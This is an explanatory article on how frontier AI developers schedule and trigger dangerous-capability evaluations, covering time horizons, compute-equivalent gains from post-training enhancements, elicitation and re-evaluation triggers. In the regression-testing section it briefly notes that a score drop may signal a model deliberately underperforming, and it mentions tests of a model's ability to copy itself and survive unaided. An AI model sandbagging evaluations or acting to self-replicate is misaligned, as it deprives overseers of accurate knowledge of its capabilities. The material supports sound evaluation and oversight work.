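# Continuous monitoring and periodic evaluation of AI capability gains

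## AI capabilities after pre-training and how they are tested

Continuous monitoring and periodic evaluation are two ways to schedule tests of large general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. The tests check for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers mostly run these tests at intervals, especially before a release. A model's abilities can grow between tests because much of what it can do comes from work done after pre-training, the first and largest phase of its training.

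According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the field by a team of more than 30 people, improvements in AI capabilities come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after initial training, although larger initial runs still help. Similarly, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that scores on hard science and mathematics tests rose during 2025 largely without larger training runs.

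### One model from training to use

A hypothetical model starts with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of data. Training adjusts the model's weights, a huge set of numbers, and its developer occasionally saves a copy of them, called a checkpoint. The model's capability rises throughout this phase, but a test of an early checkpoint may show little of it because the model has not yet learned to follow instructions.

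Post-training includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both of which change the model's weights. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics. Reinforcement learning also makes a model better at using extra computation when it answers, so giving it more computation could produce gains that nobody has yet obtained.

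After pre-training, the developer's staff begin using the model, often with tools and to work on the next model. Outsiders may not know about the model for months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), the data included test scores for three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. A model's release date can therefore be a poor guide to when its abilities first appeared.

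A model's weights usually stop changing on release. In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) explain that most current models are static because models that keep learning in use tend to lose old skills as they pick up new ones. A model's capabilities can still grow after release if someone builds a better scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to break a task into steps. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Users can also have the model do more computation for each answer. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using considerably more text per answer. A third way to improve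 capabilities is to give the model access to something the developer never had, such as classified data. Researchers can express the size of such gains as the compute-equivalent gain, which is the extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement.

A model's capabilities may jump suddenly when its developer releases an update with new weights. They also rise gradually as the tools and methods used with the model improve. The developer knows when it changes the weights, but it may learn of the gradual gains only from code that an outsider has published.

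### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do something that would raise the risk of severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, describes methods that require very different amounts of effort. The least demanding compares a new model with an older one on automated benchmarks and takes days. If the new model scores consistently below one that the developer has already judged safe, testing can stop. A bottleneck assessment checks whether the model removes a specific obstacle that experts believe keeps novices from causing harm, such as the need for hands-on laboratory skill. Near a threshold of concern, this takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings need further investigation. In a threat simulation, novices work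 through much of a harmful scenario in safe form, some with the model and some without, and the evaluators compare their success.

Threat simulations give the most direct evidence of risk, but they take so many resources that the Frontier Model Forum suggests running them occasionally for the field as a whole instead of on every model. A developer that wants to test every week must, for now, rely mostly on automated benchmarks, which relate only indirectly to real harm.

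Developers compare test results with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which they have said they will need stronger safeguards. One threshold in the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the twelve company policies that existed at the time contained such thresholds. Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder to change after an inconvenient result, but someone still has to judge which test score corresponds to the ability it describes in words.

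An evaluation score depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, so an evaluator who counts refusals as failures will underestimate what a model can do. Evaluators therefore test variants that rarely refuse, fine-tune them on relevant tasks and give them good tools and prompts. They can still miss capabilities that a determined user finds later, so an evaluation can go out of date even if the model's weights never change. OpenAI's policy, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The Frontier Model Forum recommends allowing for better elicitation techniques in the future or treating results as valid for a limited time.

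### The time horizon

Most benchmarks report the share of problems solved, which is hard to compare across tests. The time horizon instead measures task length by how long a human expert takes. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and, for most of them, averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. With t as the human time and a and b as numbers fitted to the model's successes and failures, the curve has this form:

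P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(b · ln t − a))

The probability is one half where b · ln t equals a, so the 50% horizon is exp(a/b). An 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter.

The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long a model can work alone. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average, and a model's success rate varies between tasks of similar length. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

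AI time horizons have risen steeply. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the metric, found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

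Time horizon estimates are less reliable at the top of the range. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a margin, at 95% or similar, that runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe abilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the November 2026 update added longer and more open-ended tasks, including designing new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI and Google data that time horizons on real work inside the companies are far shorter. The time horizon is best read as a measure of progress in software and similar work with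 checkable results. It does not measure danger, and a model could cross a biological threshold without any visible change in its time horizon.

### Three schedules on one scale

A useful way to compare testing schedules is by how much an AI system's capabilities can change between measurements. In periodic evaluation, a developer runs a full set of tests at separate points, such as before each release or every six months, and capabilities may change a good deal in between. In continuous monitoring, the developer measures so often that capabilities can't change enough between measurements to alter a decision about safeguards. A triggered evaluation is a full evaluation that starts when a stated condition is met, for instance when the score on an inexpensive screening test has risen by a set amount. Here the developer tries to fix the amount of change between evaluations, so the dates vary.

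If the time horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/D) in m months. The table applies this formula to the two published doubling times to show the scale of growth.

| Time between tests | Growth at a 7-month doubling | Growth at a 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 2% | 4% |
| One month | 10% | 19% |
| Three months | 35% | 68% |
| Six months | 81% | 183% |

No row marks the point where periodic evaluation becomes continuous monitoring. The percentages also make progress look smoother than it is at any one company, because the trend is drawn from the best models of several companies, while each company's gains come partly in steps. The pace can also change. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno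 a la IA* (2026). METR called the estimate very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the central figure is right, Anthropic's models now improve about as much in a six-month gap between evaluations as they used to in a year.

A triggered evaluation usually relies on simple, frequent monitoring to detect the trigger, and it can be no more reliable than that monitoring. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for both light, often automated evaluations at trigger points, which may be dates or amounts of computation, and a full assessment at least before a model goes on the market. Calling evaluations "continuous" or "ongoing" does not specify how often they happen. Amazon promises evaluations "on an ongoing basis" in its policy, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the policy a score of zero for frequency because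 it names no interval.

### Three test cases

A weekly automated benchmark of a released model with frozen weights cannot detect capability gains if the scaffold, prompts and computing budget also stay the same. The score can then change only through chance or a fault in the set-up. The weekly run becomes continuous monitoring once the testers keep adding the best techniques they can find. Goemans and colleagues suggest this approach when they write that evaluations "could become continuous", with developers watching public leaderboards and code repositories and re-testing deployed models as new methods appear.

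A second company releases a model every month and evaluates each one in depth. If each release is a small step, only about a month's progress separates two tests, so for released models this schedule is close to continuous monitoring, even though it would usually be called periodic. It is closer to periodic evaluation if a release is based on a new pre-training run, or if staff are already using a much stronger model than the one on sale. A monthly schedule also leaves little time for testing, since a single time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, which could be half the interval.

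The third case is a dashboard that shows, minute by minute, what users ask of a model and what it does for them. This is continuous, but it is activity monitoring, which tracks what a deployed model does, whereas capability monitoring measures what a model can do. If no user has asked for help with a pathogen, the dashboard doesn't show whether the model could give it. Usage records can't prove that a model lacks an ability, but they can reveal one that testers missed and so prompt a new evaluation. The term "post-deployment monitoring" is ambiguous because writers use it both for watching users and for re-testing released models.

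Regression testing is easy to confuse with capability monitoring because both can use the same benchmark. Engineers run regression tests after an update to check that nothing has broken, so they choose tasks the model already does well and look for a fall in the score. A model that solves 99% of these tasks has almost no room to show a gain. Capability monitoring therefore needs tasks that the model mostly fails, where a rise in the score is the alarming result. An unexpected fall is also worth investigating, since the Frontier Model Forum notes that it may indicate a faulty test set-up or a model that is deliberately underperforming.

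## Measuring the gain from post-training enhancements

A new prompt may add ten points to a model's score in mathematics, while access to a web browser adds five to its score on factual questions. Points on different tests aren't comparable, so a developer can't use them to tell which change matters more or how much the model has improved since its last evaluation. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed converting all such gains into one unit, training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. More training compute improves models on most tasks in a fairly regular way, so it is a reasonable common measure.

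### The compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from an enhancement. Davidson and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model with training compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new score, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
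4. Divide C′ by C.

Both C and C′ assume efficient training, in which no smaller amount of compute would have reached the same score. The third step calls for an estimate, since nobody is likely to train a much larger model just to fill in C′. Where there are enough data, researchers fit a curve to the scores of existing models. If each tenfold increase in compute adds s points and the enhancement adds g points, then:

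C′/C = 10^(g/s)

Suppose that ten times as much compute adds 8 points on some benchmark and a new prompt adds 4. The prompt then improves the score as much as multiplying compute by 10^(4/8), or about 3.2. The factor is 3.2 rather than 5 because each 4-point gain multiplies the compute needed, and multiplying by 3.2 twice gives about 10.

The same 4-point gain from a prompt can be equivalent to a very different increase in compute on another benchmark. If ten times more compute adds only 2 points, the prompt's gain is equivalent to using 100x the compute. If ten times more compute adds 20 points, the gain is equivalent to using about 1.6x. If extra compute adds nothing, no amount of it would match the prompt, so the gain can't be expressed as a multiple of compute.

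Davidson and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to a verifier, a second model that rates candidate answers to mathematics problems. Its developers had switched from training it on final answers to using human checks of every reasoning step, which added about 8 points. Under the old method, a model with roughly 200 times more compute had scored 20 points higher than a smaller one. The switch was therefore equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8x.

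### Results of the 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues worked out the gains from fourteen enhancements using scores published in the research literature, usually from one paper for each enhancement. They ran no experiments of their own. They sorted the enhancements into five kinds, and the table gives one example of each, with their estimates of what it cost to set up and to run.

| Kind | Example | Gain | Set-up cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
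|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20x on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought, in which worked examples lead the model to reason step by step | Over 9x on several benchmarks | None | Up to 10x |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that tries out and rates several courses of action | Over 10x on a coding benchmark | None | About 80x |
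| Solution choice | A verifier that rates 100 answers and submits the best | Over 26x on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200x |
| Data | Orca, a small model fine-tuned on a larger model's explanations | About 10x on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5x and some were above 20x, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary by Epoch AI, which took part in the survey, gives the usual range as 5x to 30x. Some enhancements cost little to set up but a lot to run. The running cost matters to a company with millions of users, but much less to someone who wants one dangerous answer, because even a 200-fold increase in the cost of a single reply may be a small amount of money.

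Toolformer was one of the enhancements that needed the least compute, and its gain ranged from none to the equivalent of more than 20 times the training compute, depending on the task. Its developers used about 0.1% of the model's original training compute to fine-tune it to use five tools. The fine-tuned model beat GPT-3, which had about 20 times more training compute, on benchmarks of factual knowledge, arithmetic and questions about time. On a separate set of question-answering benchmarks, it beat a model with about seven times more compute. It did not improve significantly at translation, although one of the five tools was a translator.

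### Why the estimates vary so much

Many of the survey's figures are lower bounds. Where the data didn't allow a curve, Davidson and colleagues found a small model with the enhancement that beat a larger one without it, and took the ratio of their compute. Toolformer's gain is listed as "over 20x" because it beat the largest model in the comparison, so the true figure could be slightly or far higher. Other choices push the estimates up. When a benchmark had several pairs of models, Davidson and colleagues normally kept the one with the highest gain, and the inventors of a technique tend to publish the comparisons that make it look good.

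The estimates varied most between benchmarks for Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM model fine-tuned on mathematical and scientific papers. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of 1,700x on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 5x on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. When Minerva also generated many answers and submitted the most common one, the estimates rose to 1,200,000x on MATH and 6x on GSM8K. They called some of these estimates implausibly high and suspected that a straight line poorly described the relation between compute and score. Estimates from two tests of the same subject can differ by a factor of several hundred, so a gain measured in mathematics is a poor guide to what the same technique would do in virology.

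The estimated gain also depends on which models serve as the baseline. The estimate of 9x for chain of thought came from PaLM, whose largest version had too little training data for its size. This understated the benefit of extra compute and so overstated the benefit of the prompt. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with a different family of models, the gains on seven benchmarks fell to between 1.2x and 2x. On an eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the result was meaningless.

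An enhancement can also help a larger model more. Suppose that a bare model scores 50 and gains 8 points with each tenfold increase in compute, while the enhanced version starts at 54 and gains 10. At the starting compute, the enhancement's 4-point lead is equivalent to a 3.2x increase in the bare model's compute. With ten times the compute, the lead is 6 points, equivalent to a 5.6x increase. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study of pre-training methods, allows for this by treating the gain as a function of compute, f(C), where a new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. On this view, a technique's measured gain can rise from year to year even if the technique doesn't improve, because developers apply it to larger models.

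A language model without a scaffold can't browse the web or run code, so no amount of training would let it do some of the tasks that an agent can. Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for the gain in several such cases. These cases also concern evaluators most, because the enhancement has made a new kind of task possible.

### Reasoning models and the cost of post-training

The survey predates reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The first, OpenAI's o1, came out in late 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the gain from training models to reason this way. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the compute and scores of OpenAI's conventional models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions,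 GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x.

That is within the range of the 2023 figures, but the gain was much broader. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked had essentially no improvement. Those with little progress, such as creative writing and guessing where someone took a photograph, were mostly tests that companies had less reason or opportunity to train for. The estimate involves some guesswork because companies don't always disclose which older model a reasoning model came from.

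Part of the gain from reasoning models also comes from using more computation for each answer. Epoch AI separated this part from the effect of reinforcement learning using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. It found that the two contributed about equally, so if the total gain is 10x, each multiplies performance by about 3.2x. In *How well does RL scale*, Toby Ord argues instead that most of the first jump came from longer thinking, which the training had made useful. The split affects when gains can appear, because the part from training arrives with new weights, while users can obtain the rest at any time after release.

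The low compute figures in the 2023 survey are now partly out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used to take about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. Reasoning methods made it worthwhile to use far more compute in post-training, and Epoch AI argues that this is how OpenAI made GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 with less training compute overall. It cites an estimate that compute for this kind of post-training could grow tenfold every four months, but expected that pace to last little more than a year. Once post-training uses a substantial share of training compute, a developer has to count it in C, or some of the gain from more training will be mistaken for a gain from a better technique.

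### Effective compute and calendar time

A developer needs a running measure of progress to know when to test again. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used effective compute, which covers both computation and better algorithms. A K-fold increase in a pre-trained model's effective compute means that the model has improved on the relevant tasks as much as if the developer had trained the baseline model with K times the compute. For example, using twice the computation and a training method that is twice as efficient gives four times the effective compute.

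Anthropic estimated the number from test scores and planned to use a weighted mix of data sets in areas such as coding and science. It treated a fourfold increase as one sign that a model needed a full evaluation. On the benchmark in the earlier example, where ten times more compute adds 8 points, a fourfold increase corresponds to 4.8 points, so the prompt that added 4 points would have fallen just short.

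This calculation did not include fine-tuning, prompting or scaffolding. Anthropic counted them in calendar time, with a limit of six months' worth, because, its policy said, it did not yet have a metric to estimate their effect more precisely. A footnote cited the survey by Davidson and colleagues for these techniques, so Anthropic knew of the compute-equivalent gain but did not rely on it. Anthropic described the search for a combined measure as ongoing research. It would be hard to base a rule on the compute-equivalent gain, because the estimate can be 5x on one mathematics benchmark and 1,700x on another.

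Counting months requires no test and gives a result nobody can dispute, but it assumes that progress is steady. Six months of minor prompt changes count the same as the six months in which reasoning training arrived, though the second period may have brought a gain equivalent to using ten times more compute.

### Combined gains

A model in use usually has several enhancements. If they worked independently, their gains would multiply, so a 5x tool and a 10x prompt would together give a 50x gain. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns but found too few studies that measured enhancements both separately and together.

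One partial example in their survey is AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system for programming problems, whose developers added six techniques one after another. The share of problems that a mid-sized version solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, for a combined gain of about 6x. But the third technique lowered the score from 7.7% to 6.8%, and the fourth then raised it to 10.6%. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but multiplying six separate gains would have predicted the total poorly.

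Eli and Joel, working with SaferAI, which assesses the risks of AI models, tried to forecast how the combined gain grows over time. They started from the survey's figures and, for lack of data, relied on their own judgement of how well different enhancements combine. Their estimates were very rough, and they mainly concluded that the existing data could not support a good forecast. They called for experiments on combinations of enhancements and wanted to measure performance directly on benchmarks of dangerous capabilities instead of using the compute-equivalent gain.

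METR (2024) tested successive versions of GPT-4 with increasingly elaborate scaffolds on 195 tasks in coding, security, research and question answering. Before post-training, GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks with a basic scaffold. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30% with the same scaffold. OpenAI's post-training therefore raised the score about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 raised the score of METR's best agent.

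METR then tried to improve the agent itself by rewriting the prompts, adding tools for browsing and editing files, and training a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, with a margin of 6 percentage points either way on each figure, and METR did not find the increase statistically significant. Two publicly available agents did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model, so a poor scaffold can also make a model seem less capable than it is.

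METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once it has been fine-tuned well to act as an agent. If so, most of the risk of a large surprise comes from testing a model before that fine-tuning. METR qualified its numbers. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the pre-trained model, which may have made OpenAI's contribution look larger, and it had chosen tasks on which it expected agents of that generation to differ. On the other hand, it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it did not test specifically dangerous tasks, on which OpenAI might have left more room for improvement.

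Scaffolds still seem to make a considerable difference to newer models. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* describes a July 2026 preprint on Leni, a commercial agent system. The full system beat its underlying model by 11 percentage points on a spreadsheet benchmark and by about 15 on GAIA, from which METR had drawn a quarter of its tasks. These gains are only loosely comparable with METR's 8 points, because the two teams started from different models and may have given their baselines different amounts of help.

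### New capability or better elicitation

Post-training could improve a model by creating a new ability or by getting the model to use one it already had. How much a developer can learn from testing before post-training depends on which of these happens, because a patient enough evaluator could find a hidden ability early but can't find one that doesn't exist yet.

Researchers have studied this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model has probability p of success on each independent attempt, then:

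pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A pre-trained model might solve each of two problems 2% of the time and, after reinforcement learning, solve the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average success rate on a single attempt would rise from 2% to 45%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts would fall from 99% to 50%, because the training made it reliable on the first problem but unable to solve the second.

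Yue, Chen and colleagues (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, 2025) found that reinforcement learning improved models' single-attempt results in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but that the base models caught up with and overtook the trained ones as the number of attempts grew. They concluded that the training mostly made good solutions more likely and did not add new ones. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's output, by contrast, could extend the range of problems a model could solve.

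Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, and on a wider mix of tasks that included logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the original could not, however many attempts it had. Another objection to the first result is that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, and found that the trained models kept their lead at every number of attempts.

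The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. Short training on familiar mathematics may mostly improve a model's existing abilities, while long training on tasks that are rare in its original data adds new ones. None of the studies tested models' ability to help with weapons or hacking, so it is uncertain how far either result applies to dangerous capabilities.

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out ability the model already has, a developer can get an early warning by giving a pre-trained model many attempts at a dangerous task and treating even rare successes as a sign of what it will be able to do after reinforcement learning. This works best where a computer can check the answers, and it still takes some skill in elicitation, as GPT-4's 5% in METR's experiment suggests. If reinforcement learning adds new ability, the same test could find nothing and the model could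 still become dangerous a few weeks later. A developer rarely knows in advance which case applies. Early success is good evidence of danger, but the developer still has to test again after reinforcement learning because finding nothing early on is only weak evidence of safety.

One commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guesses that the amount of hidden ability in models has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because companies have brought out much of it through reinforcement learning. The commenter suspects that models still underperform on untidy tasks with no clear right answer, and suggests estimating a rough upper limit on the gap by assuming that a model could do as well on these tasks as on the kinds it was trained on. This is speculative, but evaluators could use the method to set a cautious estimate where direct tests are weak.

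*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers trained models to do without a scaffold what another model did with one. Models of the same size as the scaffolded model never matched its performance, but the gap narrowed or closed when the trained models were larger or reasoned for longer, or when the scaffold was simpler. The paper's explanation is that, if an unproven assumption in the theory of computation holds, a scaffold can carry out a search that a model with only a short chain of reasoning cannot. An evaluator who only fine-tunes a model will therefore miss some of the gain that a scaffold would give a model of that size.

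### Inference, systems and asset gain

Some capability gains can appear without any advance in the underlying model. Goemans and colleagues group these gains by what a person needs to produce them. Inference gains come from using more computation per answer. Systems gains come from scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose, and asset gains come from restricted material such as classified data or specialised hardware. The grouping excludes pre-training and standard post-training, so the reinforcement learning used to train a reasoning model counts as part of the model.

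The newer grouping into systems, inference and asset gains cuts across the five kinds in the 2023 survey. A verifier that rates 100 answers produces both a systems gain, from the verifier, and an inference gain, from the extra answers. Fine-tuning on a special data set is a systems gain if the data are public and an asset gain if they are secret. The newer grouping is more useful to an evaluator because it identifies what a test would have to include. A larger computing budget can reveal an inference gain, and skilled engineers can look for systems gains, but a developer without access to the secret material can hardly test for an asset gain.

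Inference gains can be large for small models. Qwen3-4B, an openly available model with about four billion parameters, performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used a method that repeatedly combines a model's own attempts. For systems gains, Goemans and colleagues expect basic tools to add less as models improve, and complex arrangements of agents to add more. The size of asset gains is mostly unknown. Goemans and colleagues cite the 2023 survey for the claim that specialised data can be worth 1,000 times more pre-training compute. The closest match in the survey is Minerva's 1,700x on MATH, but this is one of the estimates that the survey's authors doubted, so it is weak evidence of what classified data would add.

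Systems gains and inference gains can be hard to separate. Suppose testers run one model on the same benchmark twice in a day. It scores 60% with a scaffold that is neutral between companies, then 95% with one that the model's developer designed for it.

The 35-point difference is a systems gain rather than progress over time, since the model and the date are the same. Some of it may be inference gain if the developer's scaffold also used more computation. To convert the difference into a compute-equivalent gain, the testers would have to know how scores with the neutral scaffold rise with training compute. The lower score is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do with good support needs the higher score. Testing only with the neutral scaffold would have understated that ability by 35 points.

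## What triggers a new evaluation

A developer that tests its models at intervals needs a rule for when to test again. Company policies and laws use four kinds of trigger: elapsed time, growth in training compute, a score on a screening test, and an event such as a release or wider access. Developers often combine several of these and act on whichever comes first.

### Elapsed time

A time limit triggers an evaluation even if nobody has noticed a change. Outside researchers keep publishing better prompts and scaffolds, and a developer's own staff keep improving their fine-tuning methods, but these gains don't all happen on one date, and there is no agreed way to measure their total. To catch them, Anthropic (2023) required an evaluation every three months in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in addition to a compute trigger.

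A time limit alone misses a large gain that comes just after a test. If a developer tested a model in early January and finished a new round of reinforcement learning two weeks later, a six-month limit would allow the improved model to go untested until July. The same limit would also require a full test of a model that had hardly changed.

The time between results also depends on how the developer measures the interval between evaluations. If the limit is three months and each evaluation takes one month, results come three months apart when the limit runs from the end of one evaluation to the end of the next, but four months apart when it runs from the end of one to the start of the next. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to start a full assessment once six months of new techniques had accumulated, and then aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. Two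 decisions could therefore be about seven months apart. To allow for this gap, the evaluators also had to forecast informally how much the model's results might improve before the next round.

### Training compute

A compute trigger calls for a new evaluation when effective compute, which accounts for both computation and better algorithms, has grown by a set factor. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic chose a factor of four, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, aimed for six.

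If a company's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to grow by a factor of k is:

months = 12 · ln k / ln g

Anthropic's example of a baseline pace is ninefold growth in effective compute a year, the combined effect of three times more computation and three times better algorithms. Twice that pace would be 81-fold growth a year, since two years of progress would fit into one. The table applies the formula to both rates. Its last column shows when tests would take place in a hypothetical 100-day training run in which effective compute grows steadily and ends at 16 times that of the last model the developer fully tested.

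| Growth that triggers a test | Interval at 9x a year | Interval at 81x a year | Tests in the 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.8 months | 1.9 months | Days 13, 25, 50 and 100 |
| 4x | 7.6 months | 3.8 months | Days 25 and 100 |
| 6x | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | Day 38 |

At the baseline pace, a six-month limit triggers an evaluation before effective compute has grown fourfold. The compute trigger comes first only if effective compute grows more than 16-fold a year, or more than 256-fold under the three-month limit in Anthropic's first policy. It mattered mainly within a single large training run, when effective compute can reach four times the last tested level within weeks. Developers know roughly how much compute a run will use, so they can book evaluators in advance.

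The main weakness of a compute trigger is that it can miss gains from post-training, which is why Anthropic paired it with a time limit. The same problem affects a measure that OpenAI proposed in late 2026. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI wants developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggested defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the N pieces of text that actually came next, then:

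loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = exp(loss)

A model that gave every correct continuation a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and lower perplexity is better. Anthropic's 2023 policy used the loss in the first formula as an example of how to track effective compute, so OpenAI's proposal uses essentially the same measure on a different scale.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values from different companies are hard to compare and that the measure does not register gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. A trigger based on perplexity alone could have missed much of the jump from conventional models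 to reasoning models, which Epoch AI estimated was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute. OpenAI, however, proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations.

### Screening scores

A screening test measures what the model can do, so in principle it can catch a gain from any source. Anthropic's 2023 policy let evaluators start with something as simple as a multiple-choice test and run more thorough tests only if the model did well. Version 2.2 of the policy called for routine preliminary assessments of new models and, where needed, existing ones. A model needed no further testing if it was not "notably more capable" than the last model to be fully assessed.

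A screening test has to set off an alarm before the model is dangerous. In 2023, for example, Anthropic planned to test whether a model could do the kinds of tasks needed to copy itself and survive without human help. The model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half of the tasks would set off the alarm. With ten independent tries, a model that succeeds about 7% of the time has an even chance of passing a task, so the alarm could go off while the model was still failing more than nine times out of ten. Anthropic reasoned that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved a lot without much difficulty.

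The choice of baseline matters as much as the size of the increase. Suppose a company releases six models in a row, each with 1.3 times the effective compute of the one before. If it compared each model only with its predecessor, a fourfold trigger would never go off. Measured from the last fully tested model, the total increase reaches 3.7x at the fifth release and 4.8x at the sixth, which triggers a full assessment. Anthropic's wording in version 2.2 required this second comparison, so a series of small increases could not add up to a fourfold increase without triggering an assessment.

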